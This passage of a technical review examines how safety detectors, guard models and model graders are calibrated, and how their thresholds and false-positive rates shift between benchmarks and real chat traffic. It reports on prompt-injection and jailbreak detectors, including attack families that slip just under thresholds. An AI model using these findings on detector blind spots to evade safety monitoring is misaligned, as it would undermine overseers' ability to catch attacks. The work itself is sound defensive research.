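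Real use differs from safety benchmarks in the form of the conversation as well as the topic. In Anthropic's June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. Some agents also work alone for a long time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on an Anthropic study, says that the median work step in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A detector that monitors such a session may have to score files, program output and the model's own text, none of which resemble the short requests in a typical safety benchmark.

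Agents also make it less clear which unit an error rate should be measured over. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls. If a detector checked every call with an FPR of 0.1% per call and its errors were independent, a harmless job with 200 calls would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The errors are probably correlated, because calls within a job share much of their text, so the chance would usually be lower. A developer who moves a detector from chat to agents needs to decide whether the error budget applies to calls, sessions or users.

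### Public chat logs

Researchers outside the companies can't see this traffic, so many use public logs instead. WildChat contains conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with a chatbot that a third party ran on OpenAI's models. Its users agreed to share their conversations publicly for research. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models, collected from April to August 2023 on a website where visitors could try out and compare models. ToxicChat has about 10,000 prompts from an online demo of the open model Vicuna in 2023, and human annotators checked whether they were toxic.

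Each log reflects the people who chose to use that service. Someone who knows that a conversation will become public has a reason not to paste in a medical record or a company contract. Visitors to a site for comparing models may ask trick questions to test the models, and a free service that requires no account may attract people who don't want to be identified. The logs are still much closer to ordinary use than a set of invented attacks, and Chatterji and colleagues used WildChat to check their topic classifier against human judgment. But all three logs predate the recent growth in coding agents, and ChatGPT's mix of uses changed considerably in the one year they studied.

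### How common are harmful and sensitive conversations?

Published estimates of how common harmful prompts are in real use differ by a factor of more than 100, largely because they count different things. The ToxicChat annotators labeled about 7% of prompts as toxic, and automatic classifiers flagged about 10% of user messages in WildChat. PreAct-Bench assumes a similar rate of malicious queries, 8%.

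OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 are far lower, but they concern mental health. It estimated that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among people active in a given week, about 0.15% had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Chatterji and colleagues report 700 million weekly users and 18 billion weekly messages in July 2025. At that scale, 0.15% of users is about a million people, and 0.05% of messages is nine million a week.

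None of these numbers can be used directly as the prevalence in the precision formula, because the developer needs a prevalence based on the detector's own definition of "harmful". A person who mentions suicidal thoughts is not necessarily making a harmful request, although some detectors should flag the message. A toxicity classifier may also flag crude language that a guard model's policy allows.

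Rare events are also hard to count. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a classifier catches all of them but also flags 0.05% of the other messages by mistake, the reported share will be about twice the true one. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could change its figures substantially. General usage samples are of little help because they contain so few of these messages. According to OpenAI's *Data Dictionary*, its Signals series rest on a sample of 100,000 messages a month, which would include about ten messages of a kind that makes up 0.01% of traffic. Chance could easily move that count to 5 or 15.

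### AILuminate and ChatGPT side by side

The table compares AILuminate 1.0 with ChatGPT use on individual accounts. The language figure comes from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

| | AILuminate 1.0 | ChatGPT, individual accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | Three suppliers, sometimes with the help of language models | Users |
| Main topics | Twelve hazards, 8.3% each | Practical guidance 29%, writing 24%, information 24% (mid-2025) |
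| Suicide and self-harm | 8.3% of prompts | Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in about 0.05% of messages (October 2025) |
| Programming | No category; hacking counts as a nonviolent crime | 4.2% of messages (2024–25) |
| Turns | One prompt and one response | One or many |
| Language | US English | Over half of active users mainly use another language (June 2026) |
| Format | Text only | 7.8% of messages involve multimedia (2026) |

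By these figures, suicide and self-harm are about 170 times as common in AILuminate as in ChatGPT. The ratio is only a rough guide because AILuminate's category also includes self-injury and disordered eating, and its prompts are written to elicit harmful answers, while the ChatGPT messages only show signs of distress.

The other topics are harder to match. AILuminate sorts prompts by the harm a response could do, while OpenAI sorts messages by the task the user wants help with. If someone asks for help rewording a threatening letter, OpenAI's scheme would file the message under writing and AILuminate's under nonviolent crimes. Investment advice would probably count as practical guidance in OpenAI's scheme. In AILuminate's, it is specialized advice, and the response is a violation only if it lacks a disclaimer. Anthropic's reports use occupations, which fit neither scheme. A developer can't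 calculate one set of shares from another, so they would have to label a sample of real traffic with the benchmark's categories.

Prompts also differ in length, which topic shares don't show. About two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to edit, translate, summarize or otherwise work on text the user supplies, which suggests that roughly one message in six contains or refers to such text. A pasted document can be long and can include alarming passages that the user didn't write. Ghosh and colleagues compared the lengths of AILuminate prompts with those in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildGuardMix, but they first removed outliers from the other two datasets. Their comparison therefore gives little information about very long prompts, where a detector's scores may behave differently.

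Single-turn tests also leave out messages that make sense only in context. Chatterji and colleagues gave their topic classifier up to ten earlier messages from each conversation because a message like "10 more" is unclear on its own. In their example, the user has asked for cultural activities to do with teenagers. The same message would be a harmful request if the previous answer had listed ways to poison someone.

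## Which calibration methods assume that scores behave the same for all content?

All the standard methods do, though each assumes that a different quantity stays constant. A developer estimates that quantity, such as a quantile, an average or a temperature, from a calibration set and applies it to every later prompt. If its value is different in deployment traffic, the calibration is wrong there.

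### Fixed quantiles and split conformal prediction

The quantile rule from the first section treats the upper tail of benign scores as a constant. Split conformal prediction is the version of this rule with the finite-sample correction and the guarantee described there. The developer splits the data, trains or tunes the detector on one part, and uses the other part only to calculate the threshold. If the *n* benign calibration prompts and a new benign prompt are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. Ignoring ties, this gives

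$$P\big(s(X_{n+1}) > \tau\big) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where τ is the *k*-th lowest calibration score. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, ten of the 1,001 places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is just under 1%.

Much of the method's appeal is that the proof doesn't depend on how good the detector is or how its scores are distributed. But the guarantee covers only an average over the mix of prompts in the calibration set. In the earlier three-category illustration, a threshold with an overall FPR of 0.985% flagged 15% of borderline prompts, which is consistent with the guarantee. If the mix changes, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies even to the average. A later section covers methods that give guarantees for each category.

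*Confidently Wrong* shows how large the error can be for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model will process. The study set each detector's threshold at the 0.99 quantile of its scores on 399 short benign prompts, then applied that threshold to three other benign sets. The last detector in the table is a general language model that answers whether a text contains an injection.

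| Detector | FPR on the calibration prompts | Other ordinary prompts | Emails and tables | Harmless prompts with trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 1.0% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 1.0% | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 1.0% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Chance can't explain these gaps, because with 399 calibration prompts, sampling error typically moves the realized FPR by only about half a percentage point. No common factor would correct all four thresholds either, because the detectors wrongly flag different kinds of content. ProtectAI-v2 stays close to its target on other ordinary prompts but flags two in five emails and tables, while the smaller Prompt-Guard does nearly the reverse.

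Recalculating the quantile on the new content brings the FPR back to 1% but may make the detector useless. For ProtectAI-v2 on emails and tables, the new threshold rounds to 1.000, and the detector misses 98% of the scams and misinformation hidden in such documents, up from 65%. For the judge, by contrast, the old threshold is too high. The judge ranks documents well, with an AUROC of 0.91 for injections that change the model's task, but it misses 80% of these injections at that threshold. Since it flags only 0.1% of benign documents, a developer could lower the threshold and keep the FPR within 1%.

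The calibration set in this experiment contained no documents. Weighted conformal prediction, which corrects for a known change in the mix of content, can't help here because there are no document scores to give more weight to.

### Scores standardized on a benign reference set

Some filters express a score as a distance from normal text. The developer calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the score on benign prompts, and flags a new prompt if

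$$z(x) = \frac{s(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

is too high. Perplexity filters can work this way. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and for a text of *T* tokens its logarithm is

$$\log \text{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Some automated attacks append a string of near-random characters to a harmful request, which makes the prompt's perplexity very high. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of *z* = 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts.

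Flagging *z* above 2.33 is the same as flagging *s* above μ + 2.33σ, so standardizing still gives a fixed threshold on the raw score. The method therefore assumes that the mean and spread of benign scores stay the same. It also assumes that benign scores are normally distributed, which the quantile rule does not.

Suppose that benign English prompts have a mean log perplexity of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 (all numbers here are invented). The cut-off is then 4.16. If benign prompts in a language the scoring model predicts poorly have a mean of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the filter flags 27% of those prompts.

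Adding such prompts to the reference set helps only a little. If they make up 10% of it, the pooled mean and standard deviation give a cut-off of 4.39, which flags 0.3% of the English prompts and 16% of the others. The overall FPR is 1.9% even on the reference set, because a mixture of two bell curves has a heavier tail than a single one. If the other language grows to half of benign traffic, the FPR rises to about 8%.

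### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

These methods convert a score into a probability of harm. Write *z* now for the detector's logit for "unsafe" minus its logit for "safe", and σ(*u*) for 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), which turns any number into a probability:

$$p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(az + b), \qquad p_{\text{temp}} = \sigma(z/T), \qquad p_{\text{iso}} = g(z)$$

Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to labeled examples by maximum likelihood. Temperature scaling fits only *T*. Isotonic regression fits a step function *g* that never decreases. It sorts the examples by score and merges adjacent groups whenever the higher-scoring group contains a smaller share of harmful examples.

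All three methods apply one mapping to every prompt, so they assume that a given score corresponds to the same probability of harm whatever the prompt is about. The medical and fraud prompts in the earlier example, which all score 0.7, violate this assumption.

Guarantees for isotonic regression have the same limit as the conformal guarantee. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses isotonic regression to estimate how often a reasoning model would repeat its answer. Its bound on the average calibration error requires calibration and test examples to be independent draws from the same distribution. With *n* calibration examples, the bound shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/6) √log *n*, so halving the bound takes more than 64 times as many examples.

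#### Temperature scaling on guard models

Hongfu Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test on guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, which covers nine guards. They fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, and used it on every other dataset, because developers often have no labeled data from the target domain.

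For the six guards that classify prompts, the correction lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on XSTest, the dataset used to set the temperature, from 15.6% to 11.1%. On the other six prompt datasets, the average went from 22.0% to 22.1%, so the improvement in the overall average for prompts comes from XSTest. Some individual errors grew a lot. For example, the ECE of one version of Aegis-Guard on ToxicChat rose from 8.2% to 14.9%.

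The same temperatures did better on model responses, where they lowered the average error for eight of the nine guards by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The exception was MD-Judge, the best calibrated of the nine on responses, whose error rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvements to the guards' overconfidence on many datasets. Dividing the logits by a number above 1 helps wherever a guard is overconfident, even if the number isn't ideal. The researchers also fitted temperatures on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data, and these reduced the error on its test set more than the XSTest temperatures did.

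Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks and tested general-purpose language models as moderators. Fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted the temperature on a random half of the items and measured the error on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of benchmarks and about equal numbers of harmful and benign items. The result therefore shows only that temperature scaling works when the mix stays the same.

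Llama-3.1-8B, one of Hu's models, flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, so it was right about 54% of the time on the balanced set. If only 1% of the content were harmful, it would be right about 16% of the time. No temperature could calibrate the model on such traffic, because a moderator that picks the more probable of two labels always has at least 50% confidence in its choice, and changing the temperature doesn't change the choice.

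#### Other mappings and other formats

*Baszta* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish with several harm categories, fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the original domain and tested them on a dataset from a new one. Macro F1, which combines precision and recall within each category and averages over the categories, rose only from 0.178 without correction to 0.218 with Platt scaling and 0.216 with isotonic regression. Choosing a separate threshold for each category using the new dataset's labels raised it to 0.603. The scores still contained most of the information, but the useful thresholds had moved by different amounts in different categories.

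The paper also reports that temperature scaling "does transfer", with an increase from 0.603 to 0.699 for a later version of the classifier. The temperatures and thresholds came from a labeled part of the new dataset, so the result is good evidence for recalibrating on target data but doesn't show that a temperature fitted elsewhere carries over.

A change of format can break the mapping even if the harmful content is the same. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on AI agent logs and on tasks with custom safety policies. Every public guard had an ECE above 30 percentage points on at least one of these unfamiliar formats. They then fine-tuned a small guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten as a prompt, a response, a conversation and two kinds of agent log. Its average ECE fell by 35 points on the unfamiliar formats but by only 0.04 points on standard prompt and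 response benchmarks, so the standard benchmarks alone would have shown almost none of the improvement.

Studies of image classifiers found similar results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature on clear satellite images and applied it to cloudy ones, where one model's ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) applied temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays to another. The ECE improved slightly at best, and confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four cases because the fitted temperatures were below 1, which pushed every score toward the extremes.

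The ECE is an average over the mix of content, so it can hide a failure on one kind. In *Confidently Wrong*, the larger Prompt-Guard had a pooled ECE of 0.062 on a set of 60 attacks and 778 benign documents, which would pass many audits. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907. Attacks made up only 7% of the set, but they contributed about 0.065 (7% of 0.907), which is nearly all of the pooled error. If half of the set had been attacks, the same detector's pooled error would have been roughly 0.45. *Confidently Wrong* also proves that if a detector misses *m* attacks with near-zero scores among *N* items, those misses add at most *m*/*N* to the pooled ECE, so their contribution shrinks toward zero as benign items are added.

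### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration needs no labeled data. It assumes that a language model leans toward one answer regardless of the input, and it measures this lean with an input *x*₀ that has no content, such as "N/A" or a blank space. It then divides the lean out:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_0)}$$

Correcting a safe-or-unsafe guard by its score on a blank prompt multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by the same factor for every prompt. WildGuard, for example, assigns a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of "safe", so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. A prompt that the guard originally gave a 1% probability of "unsafe" then gets 67%.

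The correction can help or hurt depending on the share of harmful prompts in the test. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench prompts, all of which are harmful, but rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where 13% are. One version of Aegis-Guard leaned the opposite way, toward "unsafe", and gave a blank prompt only a 29% probability of "safe". Its ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.5% on ToxicChat and rose from 50.5% to 58.7% on HarmBench.

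Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration is particularly effective for prompts. It lowered the average error for five of the six guards. But that average weights seven datasets equally, and two of them contain no safe prompts. On those two, almost any shift toward "unsafe" lowers a guard's error. Without them, contextual calibration lowers the average error for only two of the six guards. The conclusion therefore depends on which datasets are included.

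They also tested whether a guard's bias toward one label is constant. They gave three versions of Llama Guard a blank response after either a safe or an unsafe user prompt. A blank response can't be harmful, so a guard with a constant bias should give it the same probability of "safe" in both cases. Llama Guard 3 gave an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones, and the other two versions behaved similarly. When a guard reads the prompt and response together, its bias depends on the prompt, so a single blank input can't measure it. In response classification, contextual calibration raised the average error for seven of the nine guards.

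### Batch calibration

Batch calibration uses real inputs instead of a blank one. It averages the guard's probabilities over a batch of *M* unlabeled prompts and treats the average as the lean:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\bar{p}(y)}, \qquad \bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_i)$$

The method always gives a prompt whose score equals the batch average a 50% probability of being harmful. This is sensible if half of the batch is harmful. Otherwise, the average also reflects the batch's real share of harmful prompts, and the method removes that information along with any bias.

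Liu and colleagues used each whole test set as a batch. The table arranges their results by the share of harmful prompts and averages the ECE over the six guards that classify prompts.

| Dataset | Harmful prompts | ECE before | ECE after | Guards that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 15.0% | 22.6% | 0 of 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 19.4% | 20.5% | 2 of 6 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 19.4% | 16.2% | 5 of 6 |
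| XSTest | 44% | 15.6% | 14.9% | 4 of 6 |
| Aegis | 65% | 24.8% | 24.6% | 3 of 6 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 37.2% | 45.9% | 1 of 6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 16.2% | 35.1% | 0 of 6 |

The method helps most on the two datasets with the most even split between harmful and harmless prompts, and hurts most on those with the most uneven split. The share of harmful prompts may not be the only cause, since the datasets also differ in topic and style, but Liu and colleagues also suspected that it explained the pattern.

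Deployment traffic usually contains a smaller share of harmful prompts than any of these sets. If a guard's average probability of "unsafe" over a day of ordinary traffic is 1%, batch calibration multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 99, so a harmless prompt's score of 3% rises to about 75%. With a fixed cut-off of 50%, a developer would then flag every prompt with an above-average score.

### Correcting a model grader's failure rate

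A pass mark for a language model's failure rate usually relies on a model grader, which makes mistakes of its own. Let θ be the true share of bad responses, Se the grader's sensitivity (the share of bad responses it marks as bad) and Sp its specificity (the share of good responses it marks as good). The grader will mark a share

$$p = \text{Se}\,\theta + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

of all responses as bad. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

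$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends this correction for model graders and estimates sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have also labeled.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 2% of a model's responses are bad. The grader will mark 6.7% as bad, more than three times the true share, and the formula corrects this to exactly 2%. If the responses in real use are harder to judge and specificity falls to 92%, the grader marks 9.6% as bad, and a developer who still uses 95% in the formula will estimate a failure rate of 5.5%. If specificity in real use is 97% instead, the estimate is slightly below zero.

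*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) works out when the error arises, for graders that judge whether an AI agent has succeeded at a task. Let *s(X)* be the grader's sensitivity on runs of kind *X*, and *w(X)* the importance weight, meaning how much more common that kind is among the new agent's successes than among those in the calibration set. The change in overall sensitivity is

$$\text{Se}_{\text{new}} - \text{Se}_{\text{old}} = \text{Cov}\big(w(X),\, s(X)\big)$$

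where the covariance is over the successes in the calibration set. A similar expression holds for specificity.

For example, suppose the grader recognizes 90% of short successful runs and 60% of long ones, and the calibration set contains equal numbers of each. Sensitivity is then 75%. If 80% of the new agent's successful runs are long, the weights are 0.4 for short runs and 1.6 for long ones, the covariance between weight and sensitivity is −0.09, and overall sensitivity drops to 66%. If the grader were equally good at both kinds, the covariance would be zero and changing the mix wouldn't affect sensitivity. It can therefore be safer to correct the results of a mediocre grader that errs equally often on all content than those of a better grader whose errors are concentrated in certain kinds.

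Running the grader several times and taking a majority vote may not help. According to the paper, voting raises accuracy on the kinds of run where it is already above 50% and lowers it where it is below 50%. With three independent votes, an accuracy of 90% rises to 97%, but an accuracy of 40% falls to 35%, so the gap between the two kinds of run widens.

The correction is also noisy, because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, which is small for a weak grader. In the example with 2% bad responses, if the developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from 500 labeled responses of each type, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.2 percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier epidemiology research that found the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one. To correct a failure rate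 near a strict pass mark such as AILuminate's 0.1%, the developer would need an extremely precise estimate of specificity.

A grader that misses most failures may flag none, which leaves the formula nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for a commercial transaction agent that caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns. It flagged nothing in one batch, and with *p* = 0 the formula gives zero or a negative number however many defects there are.

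### If only the prevalence changes

A pure prevalence shift doesn't change the distribution of scores within the harmful or benign group, so any quantity calculated within one group still holds. Thresholds based on a benign quantile, conformal calibration, or the mean and spread of a benign reference set depend only on benign prompts, so they keep their target FPR. The Rogan–Gladen correction also remains valid, as Lee and colleagues point out, because it uses sensitivity and specificity, which are each calculated within a single group.

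This protection depends on using benign prompts alone. If a developer instead resets the threshold every day to flag 1% of all traffic, and harmful prompts grow to 2% of traffic, the detector can't catch more than half of them.

Mappings from scores to probabilities become inaccurate when the share of harmful cases changes, because the probability of harm at a given score depends on how common harm is. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared such a mapping with the Rogan–Gladen estimate for model graders, changing only the share of positive cases between calibration and test. The Rogan–Gladen estimate had an average bias below 0.007. The paper's own method, which fits a mapping from grader scores to true labels, was off by −0.14 when 30% of calibration cases were positive and by +0.14 when 70% were. But when the calibration and test shares match, the mapping needs much less labeled data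 for the same precision.

There is a simple repair for Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression if the probabilities were right on the calibration set and the developer knows the new prevalence. By Bayes' rule, with π for the old prevalence and π′ for the new one,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If half the prompts in the calibration set are harmful, a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability that a prompt is harmful. In traffic where 1% of prompts are harmful, the same score corresponds to a probability of 8%. A developer who wants to block prompts with a probability above 70% would need to set the threshold at about 0.996 on the original scale.

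Contextual calibration bases its correction on a blank input, so the correction stays the same however common harmful prompts are, and its probabilities can be right for at most one prevalence. Batch calibration changes its correction with prevalence, but in the wrong direction, because it lowers each prompt's corrected score when harmful prompts become more common.

A threshold may stop being the best choice even if its false-positive rate stays the same. Hu compared moderators by the total cost of their misses and false alarms. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items but flagged only 10% of benign ones, and it became the preferred model when at most 5% of content was harmful.

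| Method | What it holds constant | What breaks it | If only prevalence changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign quantile; split conformal prediction | The upper tail of benign scores | More benign content that scores high, such as emails or prompts with trigger words | Keeps its FPR |
| Score standardized on benign text | The mean, spread and shape of benign scores | Benign text in an unfamiliar language or style | Keeps its FPR |
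| Platt scaling, temperature scaling, isotonic regression | The probability of harm at each score | Topics or formats in which the same score means a different risk | Fails, but an adjustment of the odds repairs it |
| Contextual calibration | The guard's lean, measured on a blank input | A lean that depends on the prompt | Correction stays the same, so the probabilities become wrong |
| Batch calibration | An even split between harmful and benign in every batch | Batches that are mostly benign or mostly harmful | Fails |
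| Rogan–Gladen correction | The grader's sensitivity and specificity | More responses of a kind that the grader judges unusually well or badly | Works |

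## What happens when thresholds set on benchmark prompts meet real-user prompts?

False alarms usually rise, often to several times the target rate. A developer can lower them by resetting the threshold on real prompts, but the detector then catches fewer attacks than the benchmark suggested, and sometimes hardly any.

### From curated instructions to real chats

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's representation at each layer with a bank of harmful and benign examples. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a given response more likely. HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden states for signs of refusal. The fourth detector is a linear probe. They also tested a perplexity filter, which uses only the text, as a baseline. Testing all five on four open chat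 models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) gave 20 combinations of detector and model.

For each combination, the researchers set a threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two of the public chat logs described earlier.

On new Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR with Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, it was 23.6% with Llama-2, 11.6% with Llama-3, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral. Across all detectors, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the target on ToxicChat, and 19 did on WildChat. The table shows some of these combinations. "Attacks caught" is the average over twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training.

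| Detector and model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
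| GradSafe, Mistral | 30.4% | 28.6% | 75.4% | 35.0% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama-3 | 12.2% | 16.4% | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect, Mistral | 2.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 9.4% |

Among the 20 combinations, HiddenDetect on Mistral was the exception on both logs, as its FPR fell below the target. But it caught only 3.7% of attacks, so its low FPR is misleading on its own. Its threshold was too high for real prompts, and resetting it on ToxicChat raised the share of attacks caught to 9.4%. The detector ranks attacks poorly on this model regardless of the threshold, with an average AUROC of 0.63.

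### Chance, sample size and familiar prompts

A threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise because only ten of them score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were exchangeable, the realized FPR would exceed about 9% by chance only one time in 20. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that bound, and most still did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

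The small calibration set doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its FPR stayed lower than with the Dolly threshold. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either of them, though still imperfectly.

The detectors' reference data is part of the cause. MTK's bank contains 300 Dolly prompts, and the probe trained on the same bank. The researchers kept those prompts out of the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts resemble them and get low scores, which makes the threshold too low for everything else. Any developer who calibrates a detector on text like its training data can have the same problem. The reference data can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity filter has no such bank and still flagged 12% to 17% of benign ToxicChat prompts.

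Some of the apparent false alarms on WildChat may be correct detections, because an automatic process assigned the "benign" labels. Removing the prompts with explicit jailbreak markers barely changed the result, so a few obvious attacks labeled benign do not explain it.

### The price of recalibration

Resetting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's FPR on new ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Detection rates fell more when the threshold had to move further. GradSafe's detection rate fell by 8 percentage points on Llama-2, where its FPR had been 7.8% before the reset, and by 40 points on Mistral, where its FPR had been 30.4%.

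A developer who tested the Llama-2 probe only on Dolly would expect it to catch 95.4% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. On ToxicChat, the probe catches that share only if it also flags one in five benign prompts. After recalibration, it catches 70.5% of attacks and flags 4.0% of benign prompts.

The new threshold is much better for a team that reviews flags. If 0.1% of prompts were attacks, about one flag in 58 would be correct, compared with one in 208 at the old threshold. But the new threshold is worse for a team that wants to stop attacks, because it misses 30% of them instead of 5%.

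The losses are larger at a stricter target. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on real prompts, the Llama-2 probe caught 36.3% of attacks, and MTK on the same model caught 12.5%. The best internal detector on any model caught an average of 41.6%.

The detection rates behind these averages vary widely between attack families. At the 5% target, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.3% of attacks in the IJP family and 3.4% of those in the Zulu family. The average weights the twelve families equally, but attackers can use some families more than others.

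Detection can depend heavily on the exact threshold, as it does for the SAA family. On Llama-2, MTK ranked SAA prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of them at a realized FPR of 5.4%. At 7.6%, it caught all of them. Nearly all the SAA prompts score in a narrow band just below the threshold that gave the 5.4% FPR. A modest change in the benign prompts used for calibration could therefore determine whether MTK catches few SAA prompts or all of them.

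Tehabsim and colleagues also varied the examples in MTK's reference bank, recalibrating the threshold each time. On Llama-3, replacing 200 of the bank's 800 harmful examples with prompts resembling SAA raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same 200 examples with ordinary harmful prompts had almost no effect on Llama-3. A developer who updates a detector's examples to cover a new attack therefore has to recheck detection of older attacks, even if the FPR stays on target.

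The choice of reference examples matters even when it is random. When the researchers redrew the reference examples at random and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. MTK's released seed also seemed to favor it. Among 50 random seeds, the released one had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth.

The attackers in the study used published prompts and did not adapt to the detectors. The researchers used their own adaptations of HiddenDetect and, on every model except Llama-2, of GradSafe, so the results don't rank the detectors fairly. Catching an attack prompt also doesn't always prevent harm. In a manual audit of 40 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

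### From one benchmark to another

Other studies test the same assumption without real users by moving a threshold from one benchmark to another. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* reports that thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on UnsafeBench gave an FPR of 16% to 20% on a second benchmark. On held-out UnsafeBench images, the FPR was between 5.4% and 6.0% for the three uncalibrated scores, so most of the error appeared when the benchmark changed.

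With the threshold set on UnsafeBench, a score averaged over 15 wordings of the safety question had an FPR of 6.0% on that benchmark and 17.4% on HoliSafe-Bench. The share of unsafe inputs caught also rose, from 29.7% to 40.7%. Safe and unsafe inputs both scored higher on HoliSafe-Bench, so the old threshold was effectively too low. The task also changed, from judging an image in UnsafeBench to judging an image together with a question in HoliSafe-Bench.

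Fomin repeated the leave-one-dataset-out experiment on prompt attacks, described earlier, with three more language models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on familiar datasets and 0.912 on unseen ones. The other models showed a similar or larger drop, from above 0.99 on familiar datasets to between 0.829 and 0.920 on unseen ones.

The threshold that maximized F1 also varied between datasets. Fomin found values from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav. Using 0.5 everywhere lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on deepset, but by less than one point on jayavibhav.

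Some of that range comes from prevalence, the share of examples that are malicious. In BIPIA, that share is 95%, so a detector that flags nearly everything gets a good F1. But prevalence doesn't explain deepset's best threshold. If only prevalence mattered, that threshold would be higher than jayavibhav's, because 37% of deepset's examples are malicious, compared with 50% of jayavibhav's.

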